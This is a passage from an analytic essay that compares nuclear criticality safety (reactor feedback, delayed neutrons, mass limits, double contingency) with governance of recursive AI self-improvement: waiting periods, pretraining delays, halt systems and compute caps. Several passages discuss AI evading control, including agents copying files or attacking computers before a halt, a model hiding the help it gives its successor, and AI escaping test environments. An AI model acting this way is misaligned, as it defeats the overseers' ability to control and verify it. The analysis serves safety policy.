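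*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is right that the margin can be very narrow, but prompt criticality doesn't by itself cause an explosion. Quenching also doesn't protect people nearby. The 1999 accident at Tokai-mura, Japan, very probably went past prompt critical. Its first spike produced only about 2 percent of the fissions, the reaction continued for nearly 20 hours, and two workers died.

### When feedback raises k

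Heat can also raise k. In 1955, operators of EBR-1, an experimental reactor in Idaho, stopped the flow of coolant to study how the reactor responded to rising power. The fuel rods bowed slightly inward as they warmed, which increased k. The time for power to grow 2.7-fold fell from 60 seconds to 0.9 seconds. An operator then mistakenly triggered the slow, motor-driven control rods instead of the fast shutdown. The error delayed the shutdown by no more than two seconds, but nearly half the core melted.

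The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine had a larger flaw of this kind. Graphite slowed its neutrons, while the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons but the graphite kept slowing them, so k rose and the reactor produced more heat. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. As the rods began to enter the core, these sections displaced water and briefly raised k near the bottom. On April 26, 1986, during a test at low power, the emergency shutdown therefore added to the surge it should have stopped. According to the standard account, summarized in *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026), the reactor went prompt critical in its final second.

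Nobody knows which of these designs AI research resembles. If better software only lengthened the queue of experiments waiting for a fixed stock of chips, the limited supply of chips could act as a quench. If better AI systems also learned more from each experiment, the feedback would instead speed up further improvement. A reactor designer can calculate the sign and size of such effects before startup, but AI developers would have to infer them from a handful of model generations.

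### Generation time in AI research

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes generation time central to the theory of AI feedback. Real self-improvement moves in steps, because somebody has to build and run an improved system before it can help with the next one, but most models treat progress as continuous. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to travel between them.

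Suppose every generation takes at least a week. A year then contains at most 52 generations, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains are. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into that time. The next table compares three cases in which the first generation takes 12 months.

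| Pattern | First four generations (months) | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| 12 divided by the generation's number | 12, 6, 4, 3 | 2.9 years | 7.5 years |
| Each half the one before | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |

In the second case, the total time keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. Only the third case fits infinitely many generations into a finite time, two years. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. The other requirement is that the gains add up without limit, even if each is smaller than the last.

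The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the third kind in 1985. If AI did all the research needed to double computer speed, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so computer speed would grow without limit within four years. In practice, Ord expects every loop to reach a minimum time per generation. Designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. Changing the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but he expects the gains from that loop to run out unless the model itself improves.

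Ord concludes that growth could be faster than exponential for a while and then settle into a very fast exponential once generations stop getting shorter. That could still be far too fast for safety. If generations stopped shortening at one month and each one doubled capability, capability would then grow 4,096-fold in a year.

His own examples show why the test for infinity is a poor safety limit. Two loops each start with a capability of 1 and a first generation of one year. In the first loop, the generation time shrinks too slowly for capability to reach infinity, but each generation multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. After four generations, or about two years, capability is a 620-digit number. The second loop meets both conditions, with generation times that shrink slightly faster and gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Its capability is only about 3 by then, and it takes about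 a century to reach infinity.

His policy proposal is more useful. He suggests that leading developers report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Developers would need a common definition of a generation, since they update models in many small steps. They could measure from when a model starts helping with research to when a successor built with that help takes over the same work. They would also have to report the gain per generation, because a 1 percent gain every month is less alarming than a tenfold gain every year.

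### What delays AI feedback now

Pesce, of the University of Sydney, argued in July 2026 that AI development has its own delayed neutrons. Training a new generation of models takes months. Building a chip plant takes three to four years, and building its power supply takes longer. People also have to approve some changes, such as changing an AI system's goals, loosening a test it must pass, or changing how far it may act on its own. Together these delays keep the self-improvement loop slow enough for institutions to respond.

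His comparison of interest rates illustrates the same point as the formula at the start of this section. Money that grows 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, while anything that grows 7 percent a minute doubles in about ten minutes. Both follow the same exponential curve, so we can't tell from the label "compound interest" whether people can keep up with AI progress.

Pesce thinks these delays are eroding. Researchers are building systems that improve while in use, without waiting for the next training run. Competition gives companies a reason to drop approvals, because each one takes time and a rival may skip it. Pesce calls all of the delays contingent, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that no cleverness inside the loop can shorten the construction of chip plants and power stations. His statement about construction seems closer to the truth for the next few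 years, but slow construction may not help much.

A slow path controls the pace of growth only if the fast paths can't sustain growth without it. Delayed neutrons control the pace in a reactor because the multiplication factor from prompt neutrons alone is below 1. If AI research could keep accelerating through software alone on existing chips, the years needed to build a new chip plant would limit its eventual size but not its speed in the meantime. The counterpart of prompt criticality would be the point at which quick changes, such as better tools and short rounds of further training, sustain self-improvement without a new pretraining run or a human decision.

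A toy calculation shows how much the slow share matters. The loop stays slow as long as

k × (1 − delayed share) < 1

In uranium, 0.65 percent of neutrons are delayed, so k can rise only to 1.0065 before the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for AI, but if 40 percent of its feedback passed through long training runs, k could rise to 1.67 before the faster feedback became self-sustaining. If that share fell to 10 percent, the limit would drop to 1.11. AI development may therefore have a much wider band of slow growth than a reactor, but the band would narrow as developers found quicker ways to improve their models, even if k stayed the same.

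Pesce chooses insurers as a governor that can act quickly enough, because they can change prices without waiting for a legislature. They already adjust premiums for drivers whose cars record how they brake. But insurers set prices largely from past losses, and there are none from runaway AI research. Pesce also accepts that the state must at some point take over from insurers.

### Waiting periods, postponed training and halt systems

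Developers and governments can add delays deliberately. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His main proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

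A fixed wait lengthens each generation. A 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. If each generation doubled software efficiency, the most it could grow in a year would be 64-fold with the 60-day wait and about 67-million-fold with the 14-day wait. A fixed wait also slows the loop by a larger proportion as generations get shorter. Adding 75 days makes a six-month generation about 40 percent longer, but it makes a one-month generation three and a half times as long.

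The wait doesn't lower k, and research continues during it with the older model. Suppose a company makes 1.5 units of progress a month with its old model and 2 with the new one. Over a wait of two and a half months, it makes 1.25 fewer units of progress than it would have with the new model, which the new model could make up in about 19 days. The successor may also be a bigger step up than it would have been without the wait, because the company had longer to work on it.

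The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has modeled the effects of a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months. It would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates are very uncertain and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

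Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. By the same modeling, the wait would delay the two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if the company kept it in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Two weeks is short for testing a new model, especially if METR is right that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled, but the trial can show whether staff can follow such a rule.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which lengthens one generation once. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the six weeks, so the later run can start with better methods. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei considers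 the delay "very substantial" by a different measure. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can lose much of its lead in six weeks even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

The postponement may matter more for the work done during it than for the time it adds. Anthropic wants to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if that work falls short by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. This leaves fewer people turning new ideas into better models, which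 should reduce the gain per generation rather than add time, though nobody has published an estimate of the reduction.

OpenAI's halt system does neither. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. *Managing frontier AI risk* groups such controls with sandboxes, which isolate models during research, and close monitoring of the models OpenAI's staff use.

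Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the system has to stop. A pile that doubles every two minutes grows by about 22 percent in that time, but one that doubles every 1.2 seconds grows about a billionfold. For a research loop with generations of weeks or months, 35 seconds is negligible. But an AI agent copying files or attacking a computer could do a lot of harm in that time, and the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to act. After a halt, the loop can restart with the same gain per generation.

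| Measure | Effect on the loop | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lengthens every generation it covers | about 2 months |
| 14-day wait, if kept up | Lengthens every generation it covers | about 2 weeks |
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Lengthens one generation | no separate estimate; 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Moving staff to alignment | Lowers the gain | no estimate |
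| 35-second halt | Only stops the process | none |

### Delays that people can remove

The main weakness of the comparison is that physics fixes the delay in a reactor, while delays in AI development are partly a choice. The fragments of a uranium nucleus release their late neutrons on a schedule that no operator can speed up to gain an advantage. But an AI company that observes a 90-day wait may lose ground to one that doesn't, which is a reason to put the rule into law. Lifland argues that a domestic law would still be too weak, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

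Inspectors would also have to verify a deliberate delay by establishing that the new model did no research during the wait. This could be difficult because staff might be using the model for ordinary programming, and some of that code could end up in the next training run. If the model had the goal of speeding up its successor's development, it might be able to hide the help it gave.

People can lengthen a delay they have chosen, while a reactor designer has to work with the 0.65 percent of fission neutrons that uranium releases late. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait as models improve. To set its length, the agency would need to know how long a generation takes without the wait, how much each generation improves on the last, and how long evaluators need to test a new model. Ord's reporting proposal would supply the time per generation.

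## What limits can be set when the factor is unknown

A waiting period lengthens each generation of AI but does not change the gain per generation. To limit the gain, a developer or regulator would need AI counterparts to a nuclear plant's controlled parameters, such as mass and vessel shape. AI developers can measure several quantities that might serve this purpose, but they know much less about how each one affects the feedback than nuclear engineers know about their own parameters.

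### Four candidates for a controlled parameter

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest to measure. A company can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the fraction of their capacity that was used. Outsiders can check this figure roughly against a data center's size and power consumption. More training compute generally gives a more capable model, but its link to feedback is weak. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a regulator who watched only training compute would have missed the change.

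The share of research done by AI is more directly tied to the feedback. If people must do a tenth of the work on every project, total research can't exceed ten times what the same people could do alone, however fast the AI systems are. A 50 percent cap on AI's share would allow research labor to double at most, and a 99 percent cap would allow up to a hundredfold increase.

This bound would be useful if people agreed on how to measure the share. Cotra's estimate that research labor at Anthropic has sped up about tenfold implies that AI supplies 90 percent of the effective labor. Cotra also cites informal staff reports of a 12-fold gain, which would raise the share to 92 percent. But by Anthropic's classification, Claude led only about 26 percent of the work in August. If the cap were 50 percent, the company would have passed it long ago by Cotra's measure but would still be well below it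 by its own. Only Anthropic has the records needed to calculate either measure.

Staff would also have a reason to record AI work as their own if the AI did it better. *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that in one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent performance improvement in five to seven days, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time.

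A third option is to limit the computing power that AI agents may spend on research. The company's scheduling software records which jobs use which chips, and outside evaluators could inspect the logs. Staff would have to separate research from other work, which is difficult when an agent repairs software used both to serve customers and to train the next model.

In the growth model used to define r, AI labor equals the agents' computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A. If λ is 0.8, a limit that cuts C to a tenth would make progress about six times slower. It wouldn't change r, because each doubling of efficiency would still double the number of agents that the remaining chips can run. If r is above 1, progress would still accelerate, but from a slower start.

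To break the feedback, the company would have to cap C × A, the total work its agents do, by halving the number of chips they run on each time the software became twice as efficient. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take twice as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the fifth would take six years. Measuring the work is the hard part, because a better model may learn from one experiment what its predecessor needed ten to learn, and a log of chip-hours won't show the difference.

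Finally, a limit could apply to the capability gained per generation. Because this gain is the output of the loop, the limit would cover improvements from algorithms, data and chips alike. Evaluators with access to an old model and its successor can give both the same tests. But they get the result only after the company has trained the successor, and the tests become less useful over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A large gain may also come from more chips, with little help from AI.

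### The companies' thresholds

The largest US developers have published thresholds for AI-accelerated research in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* appeared in September 2025.

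| Framework | Threshold stated as an ability | Threshold stated as a speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 | "Double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, observed or expected, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
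| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, two separate levels | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so their product grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, making the product grow 81-fold. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in that year, which would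 normally take three years.

The 9-fold baseline is only an illustration. Anthropic's March 2025 policy estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so doubling that rate meant more than 1,000-fold growth a year. The same threshold can therefore describe very different amounts of growth, depending on the baseline.

None of these thresholds is set as a distance from a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic comes closest with its further condition that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring "even greater acceleration", but the company attaches no number to it. A limit on speed is more like a limit on a pile's neutron count than a limit on k, because a developer could cross it with k at zero or stay below it with k just above 1.

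A different problem with the thresholds for full automation is that a loop could become self-sustaining while people still contribute to it. A company that waited until it no longer needed any researchers might pass the critical point long before then. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to set thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements.

The companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level. A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework gives no criterion for "superhuman" and does not define which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. It adds that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but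 not for self-improvement.

Outside reviews of Anthropic have mattered. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the argument adequately supported that conclusion.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

On October 26, 2026, in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after it had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On November 2 the company disclosed that it had already missed such an acceleration and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had now met the threshold. The company based this judgment on its general pace of progress and its expectations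 for later models, not on the observed effects of the models it already had.

The day before, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged with some uncertainty that it did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

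Others thought the observed evidence was already enough. Cotra argued on November 6 that METR's findings showed Anthropic had crossed the threshold as the policy worded it. METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed it by July 15, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmark scores reflect finished research and a company that waits for them will decide late. Nuclear analysts also judge an arrangement before anyone assembles it, but they can test their program on measured assemblies. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and the filing doesn't identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date. Readers therefore know that Anthropic expects to cross the line but can't judge how good the forecast is.

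The policy's response to the threshold is mainly security and monitoring. Anthropic plans ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers. It also wants to keep complete logs of critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for threats from human and AI insiders. It plans to test Claude's behavior systematically, try harder to break its safeguards, and have its risk reports reviewed externally. These measures might catch a model that sabotaged its successor, but none limits how much research AI systems do.

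On November 10 Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". It took measures that affect the pace 20 days later, when it announced its 14-day wait and postponed its next pretraining run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented the company's actions as first steps toward the legislation he proposes.

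### The fourfold step and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closer to a subcritical margin. It set levels of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. To avoid overshooting a level, the company tested models each time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of training compute that older methods would have needed to produce a model of the same quality, so it rises with better algorithms as well as with more chips.

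The safety buffer has to be larger than the step between tests. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would arise. If a model becomes dangerous at 100 units, the warnings should start at about 17. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below 17 units and gets no warning, then tests again after a fourfold increase, just below 67 units, which is still short of the danger. With a threefold buffer, the warnings would start at 33 units, and a company that tested just below that point might not test again until about 130, when the model would already be dangerous.

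This arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that the tests give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic would have needed to know how each dangerous skill grows with effective compute to show that, and some skills appear abruptly. Later stages of training and better tools can also add capability without a larger pretraining run, which is why the policy also required tests every three months.

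In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold step, extended the three months to six, and replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of further progress. The February 2026 version replaced the whole system of levels. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, under which developers should make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. It is now more candid about what the tests can prove, but the change removed the only numerical margin in the policy.

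### Training caps as mass limits

Proposed treaty caps on training compute are the closest equivalent in AI governance to a mass limit. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this cap would have ruled it out. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposed a cap of 10²⁷, which is 1,000 times higher.

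A compute cap has the practical advantages of a mass limit. It is a single number, inspectors can check it against physical equipment, and it applies whatever the developer intends. But the safe amount of compute depends on how the developer uses it.

Likewise, a uranium solution that is safe in a wide, shallow tray may go critical if a worker pours it into a bucket. Plants can avoid this by basing the mass limit on the worst shape, which is close to a sphere, and the worst concentration, so that the limit holds in any vessel.

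The worst case for training compute is the most efficient algorithm anyone could find, and nobody knows how efficient that would be. Better algorithms make a fixed compute cap less restrictive each year. The next table shows how much compute today's methods would need, as a multiple of the cap, to match a model trained at the cap in later years. It uses the range of published estimates for efficiency growth.

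| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 16 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a compute cap of 10²⁴ would in a little over six years permit models as capable as those a cap of 10²⁷ permits today. In practice, the cap would probably loosen more slowly, because some methods help mainly in very large runs and researchers under a cap couldn't try them there. Even so, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed in 2023 that software, which a compute cap doesn't directly limit, had driven about half of the previous five years' progress.

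Regulators could lower the cap as algorithms improve. To offset threefold annual growth, they would have to cut it to a third every year, so a cap that began at 10²⁴ would be about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Many more organizations own enough chips for a run of that size, so inspection would become much harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which addresses the problem directly, but research is harder to inspect than chips.

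The human brain gives a rough idea of how low a safe cap might have to be. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning up to age 30 would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations. The comparison is loose because evolution had already shaped the brain, but it gives no assurance that a run of 10²⁴ operations would stay below human ability, whatever the algorithm.

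### Does greater ignorance call for a larger margin?

If nobody can locate the threshold, perhaps AI developers should stay much further from it than a nuclear plant does. The limit should be lower when less is known about AI feedback, because the possible error is larger. On current estimates of r, a margin as large as the error would allow little or no feedback.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches this conclusion by imagining a car in thick fog. The driver is going 90 kilometers an hour and knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Häggström took Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to about 50, although the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude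 would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days.

A safety margin depends on the scale used to measure it, and several scales are possible for AI. If a regulator wants to stay 5 percent below a compute threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the limit measured in operations is 0.95 × 10²⁴. But researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where 5 percent less is 10²²·⁸, about a sixteenth of the threshold. Nuclear engineers don't face this choice, because k has a natural unit and its threshold is exactly 1.

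A margin also needs a bound on the error. Greater uncertainty calls for a larger margin, up to the point where nothing can be permitted. Suppose analysts expect the threshold at 100 on an agreed scale, their errors follow a bell curve, and they accept a 1 percent chance of crossing it. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 10, they can set the limit at 77. A standard deviation of 30 lowers the limit to 30, and above 43 they can permit nothing.

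But this result depends on having a central estimate. Without one, greater uncertainty can make the next step look safer. If the analysts know only that the threshold lies somewhere in the next 100 units of progress, with every position equally likely, the next unit carries a 1 percent risk of crossing it. If the range is 1,000 units instead, that risk falls to 0.1 percent.

Häggström's picture therefore depends on the driver being near the canyon. A driver in fog on an unknown plain has less reason to stop than one who has just passed a sign for the canyon. The comparable evidence about AI research includes METR's estimate of a doubled pace, its failure to find an obvious bottleneck, and central estimates of r above 1. This evidence is a strong reason to slow down, and ignorance alone would not be an adequate substitute for it.

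Without a scale and a bound on error, a regulator has two poor options. It could forbid any activity that might contribute to feedback. That ban would cover the 2016 project that used AI to design neural networks, and arguably the optimizing compiler, because nobody can prove that a loop containing them stays subcritical. Or it could pick a number that seems cautious, such as a cap of 10²⁴ or a wait of 14 days, without the record of errors that supports the nuclear industry's added margin.

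### Crude limits that change with the evidence

An arbitrary limit can still be better than none if people revise it, as Hanford's staff did once they had measurements. The driver in the fog can also choose a speed between 85 kilometers an hour and zero that is slow enough to stop within the visible distance. The driver doesn't need to know where the edge is to do this, but must be able to see it before reaching it.

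For AI, the limit could depend on how far ahead a developer can predict the results of its next step. A regulator could require the developer to publish a forecast of each generation's gain, with a range of error, before training begins. If the gain fell within that range, the developer could give its agents somewhat more computing power in the next round. If the gain exceeded the range, the regulator would reduce the allowance until the developer could explain why the forecast was too low.

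After several rounds, the forecasts would supply two of the things a margin needs, an agreed scale and a record of errors on it. But at six generations a year, one company would need almost ten years to collect the 59 results that nuclear analysts want when they can't assume their data follow a bell curve. Small models could supply results faster, if their errors turned out to resemble those of large models.

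A limit that responds to evidence fails if the evidence arrives after the step the limit should have prevented, and Anthropic has admitted that it once recognized an acceleration only afterward. This favors a limit that starts low and is quicker to tighten than to relax. It also helps to write down in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the limit, because a company about to train a profitable model will find reasons to call the old one outdated.

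Amodei calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits, including new medical treatments, would arrive later. He also believes that companies can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. This reverses the burden of proof in a nuclear plant, whose owner must show that a process is subcritical before starting it.

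Anthropic adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious objection to a limit that binds only one company, but a weaker one to a treaty or law that binds them all.

A limit set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. A nuclear plant with an unnecessarily low limit pays for extra containers and shipments. An unnecessarily low limit on AI research could do far more harm, since people could die if it delayed medical treatments, but governments could lift it once they had better evidence. If the limit were too high and a self-sustaining loop produced systems that nobody could control, governments might be unable to correct the mistake.

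Lifting a limit is dangerous if the technology has kept improving while the limit was in force. Suppose a treaty froze the size of the largest training runs for two years while chips and algorithms improved at the combined 9-fold annual rate in Anthropic's example. The first unrestricted run could then be an 81-fold jump in effective compute, far larger than the steps the treaty was meant to prevent. Regulators could raise the limit gradually instead. With the fourfold steps in Anthropic's 2023 policy, this would take four rounds, with time to test the models after each.

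## The double-contingency principle and whether AI safeguards can meet it

A limit on mass or computing power gives little protection if a single mistake can push the process past it. Nuclear plants therefore pair their limits with the double-contingency principle, a design rule that at least two things must go wrong before a criticality accident can happen. Each such failure, such as an overloaded vessel or a flooded room, is called a contingency.

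The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the double-contingency principle in ANSI/ANS-8.1, the main American standard for handling fissile material outside reactors. ANS (2026) restated in May that designs should require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions" before an accident is possible. The NRC rule on spent-fuel storage has similar wording but refers to "concurrent or sequential" changes.

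### Unlikely, independent and concurrent

The NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005), a guide for staff who review license applications, explains that an unlikely change should happen rarely or never during the plant's lifetime. If a change happens regularly, designers can't count it as a contingency, and each occurrence suggests a fault in the design. The NRC also objected when gaseous diffusion plants that enriched uranium relied on events being unlikely without identifying the controls that made them so. Few events are unlikely without such controls, apart from earthquakes, floods and similar outside events.

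Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely. They are concurrent if the effect of one lasts until the other happens, even if they begin months apart.

The time it takes to find a fault therefore matters as well as how often faults occur. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail once every ten years. If each failure goes unnoticed for a year, they will be out of action together about once every 50 years. If staff find and repair each failure within a week, that will happen about once every 2,600 years.

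### An overloaded vessel

The *Example Margin of Safety Statement* (1999), in a US Department of Energy review guide, describes a system that stays subcritical if a worker loads a double batch. The system can go critical only with a quadruple batch and full water reflection.

Both the mass and the surroundings have to change. DOE's *Helpful Rules of Thumb* (1999) doesn't generally count the failure of a single procedure as a contingency, and it lists slightly oversized batches among the errors that deserve extra scrutiny. A flood, or a fire that sets off the sprinklers, generally does count. The example is therefore still valid even if losing count once caused all three extra batches, because the water would need a separate cause.

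The analyst also has to look for a single event that could cause both changes. In a fire, for instance, staff might gather material in one place just before the sprinklers soak it.

A smaller margin would be harder to defend. If three batches were enough for criticality and one operator did all the loading, that person could cause an accident by making the same mistake twice. The NRC guide gives this as an example of a design that fails the double-contingency principle.

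### Why counting barriers isn't enough

The double-contingency principle concerns changes in conditions, though engineers can easily mistake it for a rule that every process needs two barriers. The NRC explains that two controls may be unnecessary or insufficient. A thick steel vessel can be enough by itself if its shape keeps the solution subcritical and no credible event could make it leak, corrode or bulge. But even two controls are too few if another credible route to an accident bypasses both.

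Suppose workers want to move uranium solution into a large tank that is safe only for dilute solutions. The NRC generally doesn't accept two samples that both show a low concentration as two contingencies, because it is hard to rule out something that affected both. In its example of an acceptable arrangement, two operators draw separate samples, the laboratory analyzes them by different methods, a supervisor keeps the key to the pump, and a detector automatically closes a valve if the solution is too concentrated.

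US agencies have disagreed about processes that control only one parameter. According to DOE's *Process Analysis cont'd* (2007), such a process doesn't meet the double-contingency principle if an accident is credible. The NRC prefers control of two parameters but accepts two controls on one parameter if no single failure could defeat both. DOE's position is easier to check, since controls on the same parameter often rely on the same measurement. DOE also warns against "simplistic formulas", such as declaring an accident not credible because four controls would have to fail.

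The double-contingency principle is a recommendation in the ANS standard, worded with "should", and not the standard's main requirement. That requirement, worded with "shall", is to determine before starting or changing a process that all of it will be subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions. Tripp, in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, describes the principle as subordinate to this requirement. Bowen and Brown (2015) report in *An overview of the 2014 revision of ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014* that enough people confused the two that the revision was meant to clarify both.

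The NRC requires new fuel plants to follow the principle, and many older plants have committed to it in their licenses. The NRC allows exceptions only in very rare cases, when a plant can show convincingly that strict adherence isn't practicable.

A plant that relies on the principle still has to show by calculation, for each contingency, that k stays below the upper subcritical limit after that change alone. An AI developer can't yet do this for a research feedback loop. The principle is easier to test on a more concrete accident, such as an AI system breaking into computers outside its test environment, because investigators can establish whether it happened.

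### When one contingency is enough

ANSI/ANS-8.10, a companion standard, covers work behind shielding and confinement. It lets managers accept a process in which one unlikely change could cause a criticality accident, provided that the accident would do little harm to people. The dose should not exceed 10 rem for anyone just outside the shielded area, or 0.5 rem for anyone outside the plant's restricted area. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. The NRC classes an accident as high-consequence if a worker could receive 100 rem.)

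Somebody asked ANS whether this contradicts the firm requirement to stay subcritical under credible abnormal conditions. ANS answered in May 2026 that it doesn't, because the main standard leaves the meaning of "credible" to the judgment of the plant's professionals and lets managers define it less strictly where there is adequate shielding.

Even with this permission, ANS wants plants to keep such processes to a minimum. If prevention depends mainly on procedures, the plant should write them so that no single slip can cause an accident. When people enter the shielded area, for example to do maintenance, the main standard applies again.

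The NRC is stricter with the fuel plants it licenses. They must rely primarily on preventing criticality accidents, so a plant can't accept one merely because thick walls would keep the radiation dose low.

### How one cause defeats two barriers

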